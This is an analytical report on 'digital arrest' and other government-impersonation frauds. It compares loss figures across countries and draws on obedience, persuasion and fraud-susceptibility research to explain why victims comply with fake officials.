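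The totals also depend on how complaints are classified. The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) describes a common scam that begins with a fake Microsoft security alert. The person who answers the victim's call then passes the victim to a supposed FTC officer. A complaint about this scam could count as technical-support fraud, business impersonation or government impersonation. IC3 gives each complaint only one type, so a change in how staff sort mixed cases would move thousands of complaints between categories.

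The FTC's total suggests that government impersonation is growing more slowly than fraud in general. Reported losses to all fraud rose by about 25% in 2025, to roughly $16 billion, of which government impersonators took just under 6%. Imposter scams of every kind took $3.5 billion. Nearly $1 billion of that went to people impersonating businesses, especially banks, and much of the rest went to other frauds the FTC classes as imposter scams, such as romance scams.

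In the US, more people complained to IC3 in 2025 than in 2024, but the average loss rose only 5%, to about $24,600. In India, complaints fell over roughly the same period while the average loss nearly doubled.

Large losses by older Americans have grown fastest. In 2020 the FTC received 1,790 reports from people aged 60 or over who had lost $10,000 or more to business or government impersonators. The number rose to 3,516 in 2021, 5,559 in 2022, 7,091 in 2023 and 8,269 in 2024. Between 2020 and 2024, reports of losses above $100,000 rose nearly sevenfold, and the money lost in them rose eightfold.

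### Couriers who collect cash and gold

Some American victims hand their savings to a courier who comes to their door. Callers tell them their bank accounts are unsafe or under investigation and have them withdraw cash or buy gold for the courier to collect, supposedly for safekeeping by the government. IC3 recorded losses of more than $55 million in such cases between May and December 2023.

Victims pay in gold mainly in the biggest thefts. Among older people who reported losing $10,000 or more to impersonators in 2024, 33% paid in cryptocurrency, 20% by bank transfer and 16% in cash. About 5% mentioned gold, compared with about 21% of those who lost over $100,000. The FTC's reporting form has no option for gold, so its staff identified these cases from victims' written accounts and will have missed people who did not mention it.

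A courier does the job that a mule account does in India. Once the victim has bought the gold, no bank can freeze it and no chain of transfers leads to the gang. But someone has to go to the victim's house, where the police can arrest them. The gang can reduce that risk by hiring people who know nothing about the fraud. In March 2024 an 81-year-old man in Ohio shot dead an Uber driver who had come to his house for a package. Callers had been threatening him and pressing him for money, and they had booked her ride. Police said she had no idea what the trip was for.

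### Taiwan and China, where the fraud is older

Callers in Taiwan and mainland China were posing as police and prosecutors long before anyone in India used the phrase "digital arrest". By the early 2000s, gangs in Taiwan were phoning people with false news about their bank accounts and passing them on to supposed officers. In 2004 Taiwan's police set up a hotline, 165, for people who suspected fraud. The gangs then turned to the mainland, where they could call far more people in the same language. Chinese police call the method impersonation of "public security, procuratorate and courts". Its central step is getting victims to transfer their money to a "safe account" while the authorities supposedly investigate.

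The Indian fraud follows almost the same steps as the earlier Chinese version, and the main difference is video. The early Chinese callers had only the telephone and false documents, sent by fax or shown on a screen. Indian gangs can show the victim a uniform and an office, and can watch the victim during the call.

The sums were already large in December 2015, when callers posing as police deceived the finance officer of a development zone in Duyun, in the southern province of Guizhou, and took 117 million yuan (about $18 million) of public money. Victims in Indian cases have mostly lost their own savings, whereas the Duyun callers reached far more by frightening someone who controlled an institution's money.

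The gangs were also working from other countries early on. Kenya deported dozens of Taiwanese suspects to mainland China in April 2016, over Taiwan's protests, and Spanish police arrested more than 200 people that December in raids on call centres that targeted Chinese victims. The model behind Southeast Asia's scam compounds, with callers in one country and victims in another, was therefore in use at least a decade ago, without the help of generative AI.

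### Other countries

Few governments publish a count comparable to India's. The figures below come from police forces, except the British one, which is from the trade body UK Finance. They cover different periods and categories, so the second column matters as much as the third.

| Place | What the figure covers | Figure | How the variant differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | All telecom and online fraud cases solved, 2023 | 437,000 cases | Callers pose as police, prosecutors and courts and direct money to a "safe account" |
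| Japan | Fake-police fraud, January to June 2025 | 4,737 cases, ¥38.9 billion | Callers show a police badge or warrant on video and ask to check the victim's funds |
| South Korea | Voice phishing, January to March 2025 | 5,878 cases, ₩311.6 billion, with 2,991 cases involving false officials | Callers pose as prosecutors or financial regulators, and some send victims to stay alone in a motel |
| Singapore | Government-official impersonation, January to June 2025 | 1,762 cases, S$126.5 million | A supposed bank employee often calls first and passes the victim to an "official" |
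| Hong Kong | All deception cases, 2024 | 44,480 cases, HK$9.15 billion | Callers pose as mainland Chinese officers, so local police seem to have no say |
| United Kingdom | Impersonation of police or bank staff, 2023 | £78.9 million | Callers ask victims to protect their money, or to help catch a corrupt bank employee |

Japan's count is the closest to a count of digital arrests. Losses there average about ¥8.2 million ($55,000) per case, almost the same as Singapore's average of about S$72,000. India's average is only $3,300, and differences in wealth explain only part of the gap. Japan's and Singapore's figures come from cases the police recorded, while India's come from complaints filed on a website, which may include many failed attempts.

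Much of Japan's telephone fraud now also involves callers posing as police. For two decades, the typical caller pretended to be a son or grandson in trouble. In the first half of 2025, false police officers accounted for about 65% of the ¥59.7 billion lost to "special fraud", the police category for fraud by telephone and similar means. Like many digital-arrest callers, they threaten victims instead of appealing to their affection, and the average loss has risen.

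Singapore has some of the heaviest losses relative to its population. In six months of 2025, scammers posing as officials there took about $16 per resident, compared with about $2.70 per American in the whole year by the FTC's count. For 2025 as a whole, the Singapore Police Force ranked government-official impersonation second among all scams by money lost, behind investment scams. Better reporting may explain some of the gap, since Singapore has a single police force and victims have one obvious place to go.

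In Hong Kong's largest known case, callers posing as mainland security officers told a 90-year-old woman in 2020 that criminals had used her identity. Over about five months she transferred roughly HK$250 million ($32 million) to accounts they named. That is nearly 10,000 times India's average loss per complaint in 2026.

The British figure combines losses to callers posing as police with losses to callers posing as bank staff. The two are hard to separate because both tell victims to move their money before thieves get it, and a single call may involve both. UK Finance's totals come from payments that customers report to their banks, so they leave out much of the cash that victims hand to couriers.

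### What the complaint counts miss

Many victims never report. Some are ashamed, and some still believe that the police are investigating them. The police turn others away, as they did Shweta Arya at first. The best way to measure how many cases go unreported is to survey a random sample of people about fraud they have experienced, reported or not. The Crime Survey for England and Wales does this, and has found that fewer than one fraud in seven reaches the police or the national reporting centre. That ratio covers all fraud, including small thefts on bank cards, so it may not hold for digital arrest.

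In a 2024 report to Congress, the FTC estimated that older Americans lost between $7.1 billion and $61.5 billion to fraud in 2023, compared with the $1.9 billion they reported. The range is so wide mainly because it is unclear whether people who lose tens of thousands of dollars report as rarely as people who lose a few hundred. Authority-impersonation fraud takes large sums, so estimates of its total depend especially on what is assumed about how often large losses are reported.

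Indian police records capture even less than the portal. The National Crime Records Bureau, which compiles cases formally registered by police, counted 29,758 cyber-fraud cases in 2024, according to The Pioneer's *Telangana ranked first in cyber fraud* (2026). Only 1,264 of them were fraud calls, while the portal received 123,672 complaints about digital arrest and related crimes that year. The Bureau keeps no data on the money lost. It had no separate heading for fraud calls before 2024, so its figures can't show a trend in them.

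Whether police register a complaint as a case depends heavily on where the victim lives. Telangana, a state with about 3% of India's population, registered 18,922 of the 29,758 cases. Maharashtra registered 2,827, although IANS reports that people there filed 283,320 complaints in 2025 and lost ₹3,203 crore, more than in any other state. Telangana's police almost certainly register more complaints as cases, so the Bureau's figures alone would make diligent policing look like a surge in crime.

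Categories also change over time. The Ministry gave its series, which includes "related cyber crimes", in answer to a parliamentary question about both digital arrest and blackmail. The government later gave the Supreme Court the same figure for 2024 as a count of digital-arrest complaints alone. The series starts with 39,925 incidents in 2022, before most Indians had heard of digital arrest. The average loss that year was only ₹23,000, which would hardly justify holding someone on camera for days. Some of the early complaints were probably about ordinary blackmail, perhaps including sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images. ThePrint's breakdown for 2025 lists sextortion separately, as 19% of all cyber-fraud cases and 4% of the losses. If officials moved such cases out of the digital-arrest category after 2024, complaints would have fallen and the average loss would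 have risen even if the gangs had changed nothing. No published breakdown shows whether officials did this.

Gangs can also switch to other frauds. Cyber-fraud complaints in India rose by 24% in 2025, from 22.68 lakh to 28.15 lakh, while total losses barely changed, from ₹22,845 crore to ₹22,495 crore. Investment scams accounted for 76% of the 2025 losses. If digital-arrest losses did fall to ₹644 crore, then losses to all other frauds rose by about ₹940 crore, which offset most of that fall. Gangs can use the same callers and mule accounts equally well to sell false share tips. But different gangs may run the investment scams, and if the higher estimates of digital-arrest losses are correct, those losses fell by much less.

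In Singapore, scams and cybercrime fell by almost a quarter in 2025, with drops in e-commerce scams, job scams and calls from people posing as friends. But government-impersonation cases tripled in the first half of the year, from 589 in the same period of 2024. Total scam losses fell 18% from 2024 to 2025, while the median loss rose from S$1,389 to S$1,644.

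## Why do people obey a caller who claims to be an official?

In late October 2026 Chief Justice Surya Kant asked what kind of people believe they can be arrested over a mobile phone (Jain, 2026). Pudhari News' *Digital Arrest Scam* (2026) reports that he also wondered how anyone in a democracy could believe such a call after so much news coverage and so many awareness campaigns. According to its headline, he advised throwing the phone at the wall.

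Lack of education does not explain why people obey these callers. Asianet Newsable's *SC shocked as educated people fall for digital arrest scams* (2026) reports that in April Kant expressed shock that well-educated people were among the victims. He mentioned a woman he knew in an official capacity who had lost all her retirement benefits. Other victims include the chairman of a textile company, a doctor and an agricultural scientist.

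Old age is a weaker explanation than it seems. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (Shang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies and found no evidence that older people are over-represented among victims of online fraud. Most of the studies of susceptibility attributed it to declining mental abilities, but some researchers argued that older people compensate by judging more cautiously. None of the 21 studies came from India, and they concern online fraud in general, so age may matter more in digital arrests.

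The Chief Justice's question also assumes that a sensible person would hang up. Psychologists have studied obedience since the early 1960s, and one of their most consistent findings is that people who are not under pressure badly underestimate how many people under pressure will obey.

### Orders in person and by telephone

Stanley Milgram ran the best-known obedience experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first. Forty men answered an advertisement for a study of memory and received $4.50 each, which they could keep whatever happened. An experimenter in a grey technician's coat told each man to act as "teacher" and to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock after every wrong answer, moving one switch higher each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was working for Milgram and received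 no shocks, but at 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, 40 men were told to give another person what they thought were increasingly strong electric shocks. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 went on to 450. Fourteen psychology students had predicted, on average, that about 1% would go that far. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered as they obeyed, so their obedience did not mean they were comfortable.

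Milgram later ran 22 more versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) takes the counts from his handwritten data sheets. The table compares six of the versions with features of a digital arrest.

| Version of the experiment | Went to 450 volts | Similar feature of a digital arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room, learner audible next door | 25 of 40 | "Officer" on constant video |
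| Experimenter leaves, reachable by telephone | 9 of 40 | Ordinary telephone call |
| Experimenter leaves recorded orders | 15 of 40 | Written rules sent by message |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | Relative or friend who objects |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 | Real officer who contradicts the caller |
| Teacher chooses the voltage himself | 1 of 40 | Caller who gives no orders |

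In the telephone version of Milgram's experiment, the experimenter explained the task in person, then left the laboratory and gave his other orders by phone. Obedience fell from 25 men in 40 to nine in 40. Milgram reported that several men gave weaker shocks than ordered, and that some of them assured the experimenter they were raising the voltage. He also found that when a man refused by phone, the experimenter could often get him to continue by coming back into the room.

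Physical presence therefore had at least two effects. The experimenter could see whether the man was obeying, and the man could refuse only to the experimenter's face. A continuous video call can partly reproduce both. The Ambala couple believed they could not break a rule secretly, the way Milgram's men had lowered the voltage. Nobody in Milgram's series gave orders by video, so we can only guess how much of the effect of physical presence a screen restores.

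The forged papers and the series of "officers" probably help the scammers in a different way. In Nick Haslam's analysis of Milgram's obedience study, definite orders made more difference than anything else. When the experimenter told the men to raise the voltage, 49% obeyed, compared with 12% when he left the choice to them. A case file with the victim's name on it turns a vague accusation into specific instructions. The supposed senior officer who takes over the call agrees with the first, so the victim never hears two officials disagree. Disagreement between experimenters cut obedience to a fifth in Milgram's experiment. The order to tell nobody keeps away the friend who might refuse on the victim's behalf.

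The one-fifth obedience rate in Milgram's telephone experiment can't be applied to scam calls. Milgram's men had volunteered, travelled to a university and met the experimenter before he gave orders by phone. A cold caller has none of these advantages. Milgram's men were also told to hurt someone else, whom they could hear protesting, while a digital-arrest victim mostly gives up his own money. Most importantly, Milgram's men faced no punishment for refusing, whereas a fake policeman threatens his victim with prison.

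Later researchers could not ethically repeat the full procedure, so they stopped it early. Jerry Burger published a version in 2009 that ended at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. He screened out people the stress might harm. Of 40 participants, 28 were ready to go past that point, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's equivalent version. In a second group, participants first watched another "teacher" refuse, and 19 of 30 were still ready to continue. One dissenter seems to reduce obedience much less than the two in Milgram's version did. In Poland, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) found that 36 of 40 people in the standard role went to 150 volts (*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*).

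Critics have weakened Milgram's results without overturning them. Tape recordings show that his experimenter often departed from the four scripted prompts and pressed people harder. Many participants also seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, although Milgram wrote that nearly all of them were convinced. If the doubters obeyed because they thought nobody was being hurt, his totals overstate how many people would knowingly harm a stranger.

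### Nurses and an unknown doctor

Two hospital studies come closer to real fraud, because the orders came by telephone and the people who received them did not know they were in an experiment. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published the first in 1966. A man calling himself Dr Smith rang 22 nurses, each on a separate ward, and asked each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label on the box gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Hospital rules forbade orders by telephone, the drug was not on the approved list, and none of the nurses knew Dr Smith. Twenty-one of the 22 set out to give the pills, which were harmless, before an observer stopped them.

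Hofling also described the situation to 12 other nurses and asked what they would do. Ten said they would refuse.

In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the study using Valium, a drug nurses knew well, at about three times the usual dose. The caller gave the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 nurses went along with the order. Because Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, their study cannot show whether knowing the drug or having colleagues to ask made the difference.

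Victims of digital arrest are closer to Hofling's nurses than to Rank and Jacobson's, who knew the drug and could ask colleagues about it. Few people know the law on money laundering as well as a nurse knows Valium, and the callers forbid victims to ask anyone. Some of Hofling's nurses said that doctors really did give orders by phone and grew annoyed when nurses resisted. Their obedience came partly from experience with real doctors, so it would be unfair to call it blind.

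### Deference, shared purpose and fear

The psychologist Robert Cialdini argued in *Influence* (1984) that obeying authority is a mental shortcut. Following doctors, judges and police officers usually turns out well, so people learn to respond to signs of authority, such as a title or a uniform, without checking whether the person really has it. In a 1974 street experiment in New York by Leonard Bickman, a man stopped 153 pedestrians and asked them to do something odd, such as giving a coin to a stranger. People obeyed more often when he dressed as a guard than when he dressed as a milkman or in ordinary clothes. In a second experiment, the guard's influence did not depend on whether he stayed to watch.

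Milgram's experiments suggest that the trappings of authority may matter less than people often suppose, and less than a clear instruction and a plausible reason for it. After Nick Haslam and colleagues adjusted for other differences between versions of the experiment, men obeyed about as often in a shabby office in the industrial city of Bridgeport as they did at Yale. When the orders came from someone who appeared to be a fellow participant, 11 of 20 men still obeyed.

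Deference also doesn't explain the role of threats. Yan (2020), in *Scams in modern societies*, studied the Chinese fraud in which a false bank employee passes the victim to a false policeman, and compared it with three standard lists of persuasion tricks. All three include authority, but none includes intimidation as a separate trick. Yan suggests that Cialdini left it out because he was writing for marketers, who can hardly sell things by frightening customers. To distinguish authority from intimidation, Yan describes a con in which accomplices dressed as plain-clothes police "arrest" a customer in a jewellery shop and take the jewellery as evidence. The jeweller obeys and is grateful, deferring to the police without being afraid of them.

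Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam reject the idea of blind obedience. They argue that people follow an authority when they identify with its purpose, which in Milgram's laboratory was science, and they call this engaged followership. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, point out that only the last of the four phrases, "You have no other choice", is plainly an order, and that participants nearly always refused when they heard it. The same thing happened in Burger's study. People who hear the fourth phrase have already resisted three, so they may just be more stubborn. But in another experiment, which used a milder task and gave different groups different phrases, the direct order still worked worst.

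To test their account, Haslam, Reicher and Millard restaged five versions of Milgram's obedience experiment with 14 professional actors, who played characters without knowing what the study was about. Actors who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave higher shocks. The sample is tiny, and the researchers measured identification afterwards, so the actors' answers may have been attempts to explain what they had done.

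Engaged followership fits some frauds very well. British callers ask victims to help catch a corrupt bank employee, and Russian callers have described arson as part of an operation against fraudsters. S. P. Oswal's callers promised to protect him if he cooperated, which made him something like a partner in the inquiry. The theory fits less well when the caller threatens ten years in prison. Milgram's participants could see that the experimenter was lying when he told them they had no choice, but a digital-arrest victim can't see that the caller is lying.

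The third explanation is fear. In 1996 the economist George Loewenstein argued that strong "visceral influences", such as hunger, pain, craving and fear, narrow people's attention to the present and to whatever will bring relief, so that they do things they know are against their interests. A frightened person thinks about avoiding arrest tonight and hardly considers what life will be like without savings. Hindusthan Samachar's *Supreme Court Expresses Concern Over Rising “Digital Arrest” Frauds in India* reports that a petitioner's lawyer made a similar point in the Supreme Court, saying that victims panic and cannot respond effectively.

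Loewenstein added that calm people underestimate how such feelings will affect them. If he is right, the Chief Justice's disbelief is to be expected from someone considering the call in a courtroom, and victims who cannot understand afterwards why they paid are underestimating how much those feelings affected them during the call.

Fear explains why victims obey in the first hours better than why some keep obeying for weeks. Panic fades, and victims controlled for a month have slept, eaten, shopped and visited their banks, so something else must keep them obedient once they have had time to think.

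### Small steps and constant watch

Frank Stajano, a security researcher at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson, a presenter of the BBC programme *The Real Hustle*, drew seven principles from the hundreds of cons that the programme had documented. One is that people under time pressure make decisions in cruder ways. Another is that a con artist who draws the victim into something illegal can count on the victim not to go to the police. In a digital arrest the caller accuses the victim of an invented crime, so even an honest person becomes reluctant to approach the police.

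Small early commitments can make people more likely to agree to larger requests. Stajano and Wilson credit this idea to Cialdini and do not list it as a separate principle of their own. In the classic test, in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian housewives to let a team of men spend two hours going through their cupboards. The request was accepted by 22% of women who had received no earlier request and 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap by phone three days before. Milgram's shocks also rose gradually, in steps of 15 volts, and a man who had just given 150 had no obvious reason to stop at 165. Digital-arrest callers ask for a name, then an explanation, then a statement and a list of assets, and only later for money.

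Innocent people may find these early steps especially easy to take. In 2004 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Rebecca Norwick had 72 people either steal $100 in a staged theft or do nothing wrong, and then a "detective" asked each of them to give up the right to silence. Of the innocent, 81% agreed, compared with 36% of the guilty, and most of the innocent said they had nothing to hide. Somebody who knows she never posted the parcel strongly wants to explain this to the officer, and to do that she has to stay on the line.

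The closest parallel to the watching and the isolation is in research on captivity and domestic abuse. In 1957 the sociologist Albert Biderman described how Chinese and North Korean interrogators obtained false confessions from captured American airmen. They isolated the prisoners, exhausted them, threatened them, granted occasional favours, enforced trivial rules and behaved as if they knew and controlled everything. Violence was often unnecessary. Most of these methods have counterparts in the Indian cases, such as Oswal's long list of rules and the Ambala husband's timed outings. Trivial rules are easy to obey, and each time the victim obeys one, he acts as a prisoner again.

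The sociologist Evan Stark developed the idea of coercive control from his work with abused women. In *Coercive Control* (2007) he argued that many abusive men dominate their partners chiefly by cutting them off from other people, checking on them and regulating small matters such as meals and spending, with assaults only part of the pattern. These women often obey even when the man is out of the house, because they expect him to find out if they don't. The same expectation would explain why some digital-arrest victims follow the caller's rules for weeks with no one on the screen.

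Digital arrest differs from domestic abuse in what happens if the victim disobeys. An abusive partner can injure a woman who leaves, and leaving is often the most dangerous time. A digital-arrest gang usually can't do anything to a victim who disobeys, so it has to isolate its victims far more completely than an abuser does.

### What people know about real police

Everything so far treats obedience as a mistake. But part of the caller's story may be a reasonable inference from how the state behaves.

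In August 2026, two months before he asked his question, Kant gave a speech in London about economic crime. The Pioneer's *Judiciary proactively responded to emerging fraudulent schemes like digital arrest* (2026) reports him noting that many people had accused investigators of misusing India's money-laundering law, alleging arrests without stated reasons and custody longer than the facts justified. He said the courts had corrected each such case, but a retired couple on a video call cannot count on that. The law allows the ED to attach property before any trial, and a court can normally grant bail only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the accused is not guilty. Roughly three-quarters of the people in Indian prisons are awaiting trial. Callers who threaten an innocent person with jail and a frozen account under this law are exaggerating a real risk.

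Contact by video call or WhatsApp can also seem plausible in India, because courts there have held hearings by video since the Covid-19 pandemic and some police officers sent legal notices over WhatsApp until the Supreme Court stopped them.

Surveys suggest that many Indians expect little from the police. In a survey of more than 15,000 people in 22 states, published in 2018 by the charity Common Cause and the research group Lokniti, fewer than a quarter expressed a high level of trust in the police, compared with 54% for the army. In Transparency International's 2020 survey, 42% of Indians who had dealt with the police in the past year said they had paid a bribe. Common Cause and Lokniti also surveyed about 8,000 police officers for a report published in 2025. More than half thought it important to use tough methods to create fear among the public, and only 41% said that officers always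 follow the proper procedures for an arrest.

Someone who thinks the caller is probably a fraud may still decide to pay. In an invented example, a woman is told to transfer her savings of ₹30 lakh, and she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the caller is a real officer. If he is, she expects to get the money back after "verification", but refusing would bring arrest, lawyers and perhaps months in jail, which she would pay ₹1.5 crore to avoid. The expected cost of refusing is a quarter of ₹1.5 crore, or ₹37.5 lakh, while the expected cost of paying is three-quarters of ₹30 lakh, or ₹22.5 lakh. With these amounts, paying has the lower expected cost whenever she thinks the chance that he is genuine is above one in six.

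Her reasoning overlooks a third choice, which is to ring the police station or a lawyer. This would take little effort and would probably settle the matter. The order to tell nobody makes it look like the most dangerous choice, because she believes that asking is a crime or will endanger her family.

Yan adds that many people in China believe money can get them out of trouble, and sometimes it does. A demand for payment, which ought to expose the fraud, may therefore make the fake policeman more convincing. Yan bases this argument on knowledge of Chinese society, not on survey data.

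The best evidence from people targeted by such callers comes from foreign students in the United States. Zhang, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *International Students and Scams*, surveyed 48 of them and interviewed nine. In early 2025 the US government had revoked thousands of student visas, often suddenly and without explanation. One student said that after all the news, anything involving a visa became the first thing to deal with. Another had taken a call from a supposed immigration officer who knew the student's name and university and said that some record was missing. A student who did not report a frightening scam explained that a warning might have spread panic at such a time. The researchers concluded that fear of losing their visas makes students hurry and overlook signs of fraud. The study had no comparison group, and most of the students volunteered in response to campus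 notices, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

The fraud can work on people who don't fear the police. Callers posing as police or bank staff take large sums in Britain, although Yan doubted that the Chinese version would work in a country like Britain and thought it would work only under an authoritarian state. Singapore has often come first in Gallup's law-and-order index, which includes confidence in the local police, and its losses per head are among the highest known. Trust in the police may help an impersonator as much as fear does, since people who think well of the police will want to assist them. If so, improving a police force could make citizens safer in most respects without making them less likely to obey a false officer.

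### Evidence from victims

Most of these explanations come from research on other settings. Milgram, Bickman, Hofling, and Freedman and Fraser studied people who were not being defrauded, and Biderman and Stark wrote about prisoners and abused women. The engaged-followership account is based on laboratory work.

Fraud research gives somewhat better support to fear and pressure as explanations. In 2014 the criminologist Mark Button and his colleagues published interviews with British victims of online fraud, who cited pressure, gradual grooming and an appearance of authority as reasons for paying. In a 2018 laboratory study, Katharina Kircanski and colleagues tried to make people excited or angry, then showed them misleading advertisements. Both older and younger people who felt the intended emotion were more willing to buy than those in a calm group. But the experiment tested responses to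 offers, and neither study isolated the effect of a threat from someone claiming to be an official.

The idea that fraudsters use coercive control has had one close test. In 2018, Cassandra Cross, Molly Dragiewicz and Kelly Richards compared the accounts of 21 Australian romance fraud victims with known forms of psychological abuse and found several of those forms, including isolation. Unlike digital-arrest victims, these victims believed they were in a relationship with the fraudster.

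In research for Britain's Office of Fair Trading in 2009, Stephen Lea, Peter Fischer and Kath Evans found that people who fell for scams, mostly offers such as false prize draws, often put more mental effort into studying them than people who did not. Victims also tended to keep their decision private, even from family, without any caller ordering them to. If the same is true of people deceived by false officials, a caller's demand for secrecy often reinforces an inclination the victim already has.

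Victims' accounts probably overstate fear and understate the hope that a quiet payment would settle the matter. Victims are explaining their losses to researchers, reporters or police officers, and "I was terrified" is less embarrassing to say than "I hoped to buy my way out". Anyone who admitted hoping to pay a bribe would also be confessing to an attempted crime.

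## How often does a fake official succeed, and with whom?

Victims' accounts leave out everyone who hung up, so researchers have to make the calls themselves to find out how often a fake official succeeds. Two American teams have done so. Both asked people for personal information, but not money, in one short call.

A person's losses depend on how likely fraudsters are to reach them, how likely they are to comply, and how much complying is likely to cost them. The same group can face a high risk at one stage and a low risk at another. Older Americans, for example, report losing money to fraud less often than younger ones, but they lose more when they do.

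### A made-up agency contacts 644 older people

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment by Rush University Medical Center in Chicago and the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, a charity linked to the US brokerage industry's own regulator. The 644 participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing and were nearly 86 on average. Most lived in retirement communities, retirement homes or subsidised housing. The researchers did not tell them about the experiment beforehand, because a warning would have biased the results.

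The team invented a government body, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and in October and November 2021 wrote to the participants about suspicious activity on a file that affected their pension and health benefits. A live agent also tried to phone each person twice, to ask whether they had authorised the activity and to seek personal details.

Of the 186 people who answered, 94 went along with the agent without scepticism. Another 17 rang the number in the letter or email, and 12 of them went along too. These 106 people made up 16.4% of the sample. Nearly three-quarters of them, or about 12% of the sample, gave personal information. Close to 5% of the sample gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, which American banks and agencies often use to check identity.

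The agent succeeded with about half the people who answered the phone, but with only one in six of those the team tried to contact. The one in six is a generous count, since it includes people who raised no doubts but gave nothing away.

| | Never spoke to the agent (441) | Spoke but had doubts (97) | Went along (106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam awareness, 1 to 7 (higher means less aware) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
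| Financial literacy, correct answers | 74.7% | 80.0% | 72.8% |
| Cognition, against the wider study's average | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Average age | 85.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Years of education | 16.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| Loneliness (higher means lonelier) | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The most reliable difference between the groups was scam awareness. People who went along were less aware of scams than those who raised doubts, even when the researchers excluded the 82 participants with dementia. But the gap was small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who went along would be less aware than a randomly chosen doubter only about six times in ten. Even the people who went along scored, on average, near the aware end of the scale.

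Doubters also scored higher on financial literacy, but on cognition they clearly outscored only the people who never spoke to the agent. Yu and colleagues suggest that people with severe impairment may be unable to answer a call. If so, dementia would make people harder to reach while weakening their judgement once a caller gets through. The differences in literacy and cognition were no longer statistically significant when participants with dementia were excluded.

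Earlier research also found only a moderate link between cognition and susceptibility to fraud. Shang and colleagues report that a study led by Patricia Boyle, one of Yu's co-authors, found a correlation of −0.30, which means cognition accounted for about 9% of the variation in susceptibility.

Age, education, income and loneliness did not distinguish the groups, but some of these results are weak evidence. Nearly everyone in the sample was very old, so although people of 90 did about as badly as people of 80, the experiment can't compare them with people of 40. Most participants were also well educated. At least a quarter of each group was in the top income band, "$75,000 and over", so the scale could not separate comfortable people from rich ones. Loneliness varied more, which makes the lack of a difference more informative, although many of these people had neighbours and staff close by.

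Yu and colleagues think real fraudsters would do better, because they use the names of real agencies and apply much more pressure. That seems right for a request of the same size. But the participants had agreed to yearly research assessments, so they may have been more willing than most people to answer a polite stranger's questions.

### An employer and a tax office

The other experiment tested what makes a call convincing. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues rang the work phones of 3,000 Arizona State University staff in March 2017. The staff did not know about the study. An automatic dialler played a recorded message and then asked for the last four digits of the person's Social Security number. The system recorded whether people pressed any digit, but not which ones, and then told them about the research.

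The researchers divided the phones at random into ten groups of 300 and gave each group a different version of the call. Some messages claimed to come from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax office, and threatened a lawsuit or offered unclaimed money. Others claimed to come from an invented payroll office at the university and warned about the next pay packet or announced a bonus.

Across all versions, 148 people entered at least one digit. The researchers excluded 37 who said afterwards that the call had not convinced them, and counted the other 111, or 3.7% of the phones, as "possibly tricked".

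| What the researchers compared | Possibly tricked | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office or employer | 3 of 600 or 39 of 600 | Yes |
| Washington number or toll-free number, both "tax office" | 2 of 300 or 12 of 300 | Yes, narrowly |
| No caller name or an official-looking name, both "employer" | 21 of 300 or 31 of 300 | No |
| Promise of money or threat | 19 of 600 or 23 of 600 | No |

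The claimed identity mattered most. The false employer tricked 13 times as many people as the false tax office, but part of that gap may come from the phone numbers, since the employer's calls showed a local number and the tax office's a Washington one. In one version, the "tax office" also called from a local number. It tricked six people in 300, while the matching "employer" call tricked 21, which is still a large difference.

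Most of those who explained why they had doubted the tax-office call said that the tax office would not call like that, or that they already knew about such scams. It made sense for a university employee to get a message about pay at work, and far fewer people had heard warnings about that kind of message. Digital-arrest callers can't rely on an employer's name, but they make their calls seem similarly plausible by quoting the target's identity number or mentioning a parcel in the target's name.

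In their abstract, Tu and colleagues single out spoofed caller ID as a key factor, but their tests only partly support this. The type of number made a difference to the tax-office call, while displaying a caller name had no statistically significant effect.

Threats worked about as well as promises, but this is limited evidence against the idea that fear makes these frauds effective. A recorded message about payroll is a weak threat compared with a uniformed man on a video call who knows the target's name. The numbers are also small enough that threats could have worked 50% better than promises without the researchers detecting it.

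Colleagues can expose a fraud quickly by telling each other about suspicious calls, and the university's staff disrupted the experiment this way. The journalism school noticed the calls within three hours and emailed a warning to all its staff less than two hours later. Some people also complained, and the ethics board stopped the calls for about 12 hours while it reviewed the study.

### How many people the callers reach

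Far more people encounter fraud than lose money to it. *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults* (Lam, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,061 older people in Hong Kong, of whom 56% had ever encountered fraud and 28% had encountered it by phone. Young people get these calls too. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 48 international students in the United States, of whom 35 had picked up a call from an unknown caller and 37 had hung up on realising that a call was a scam.

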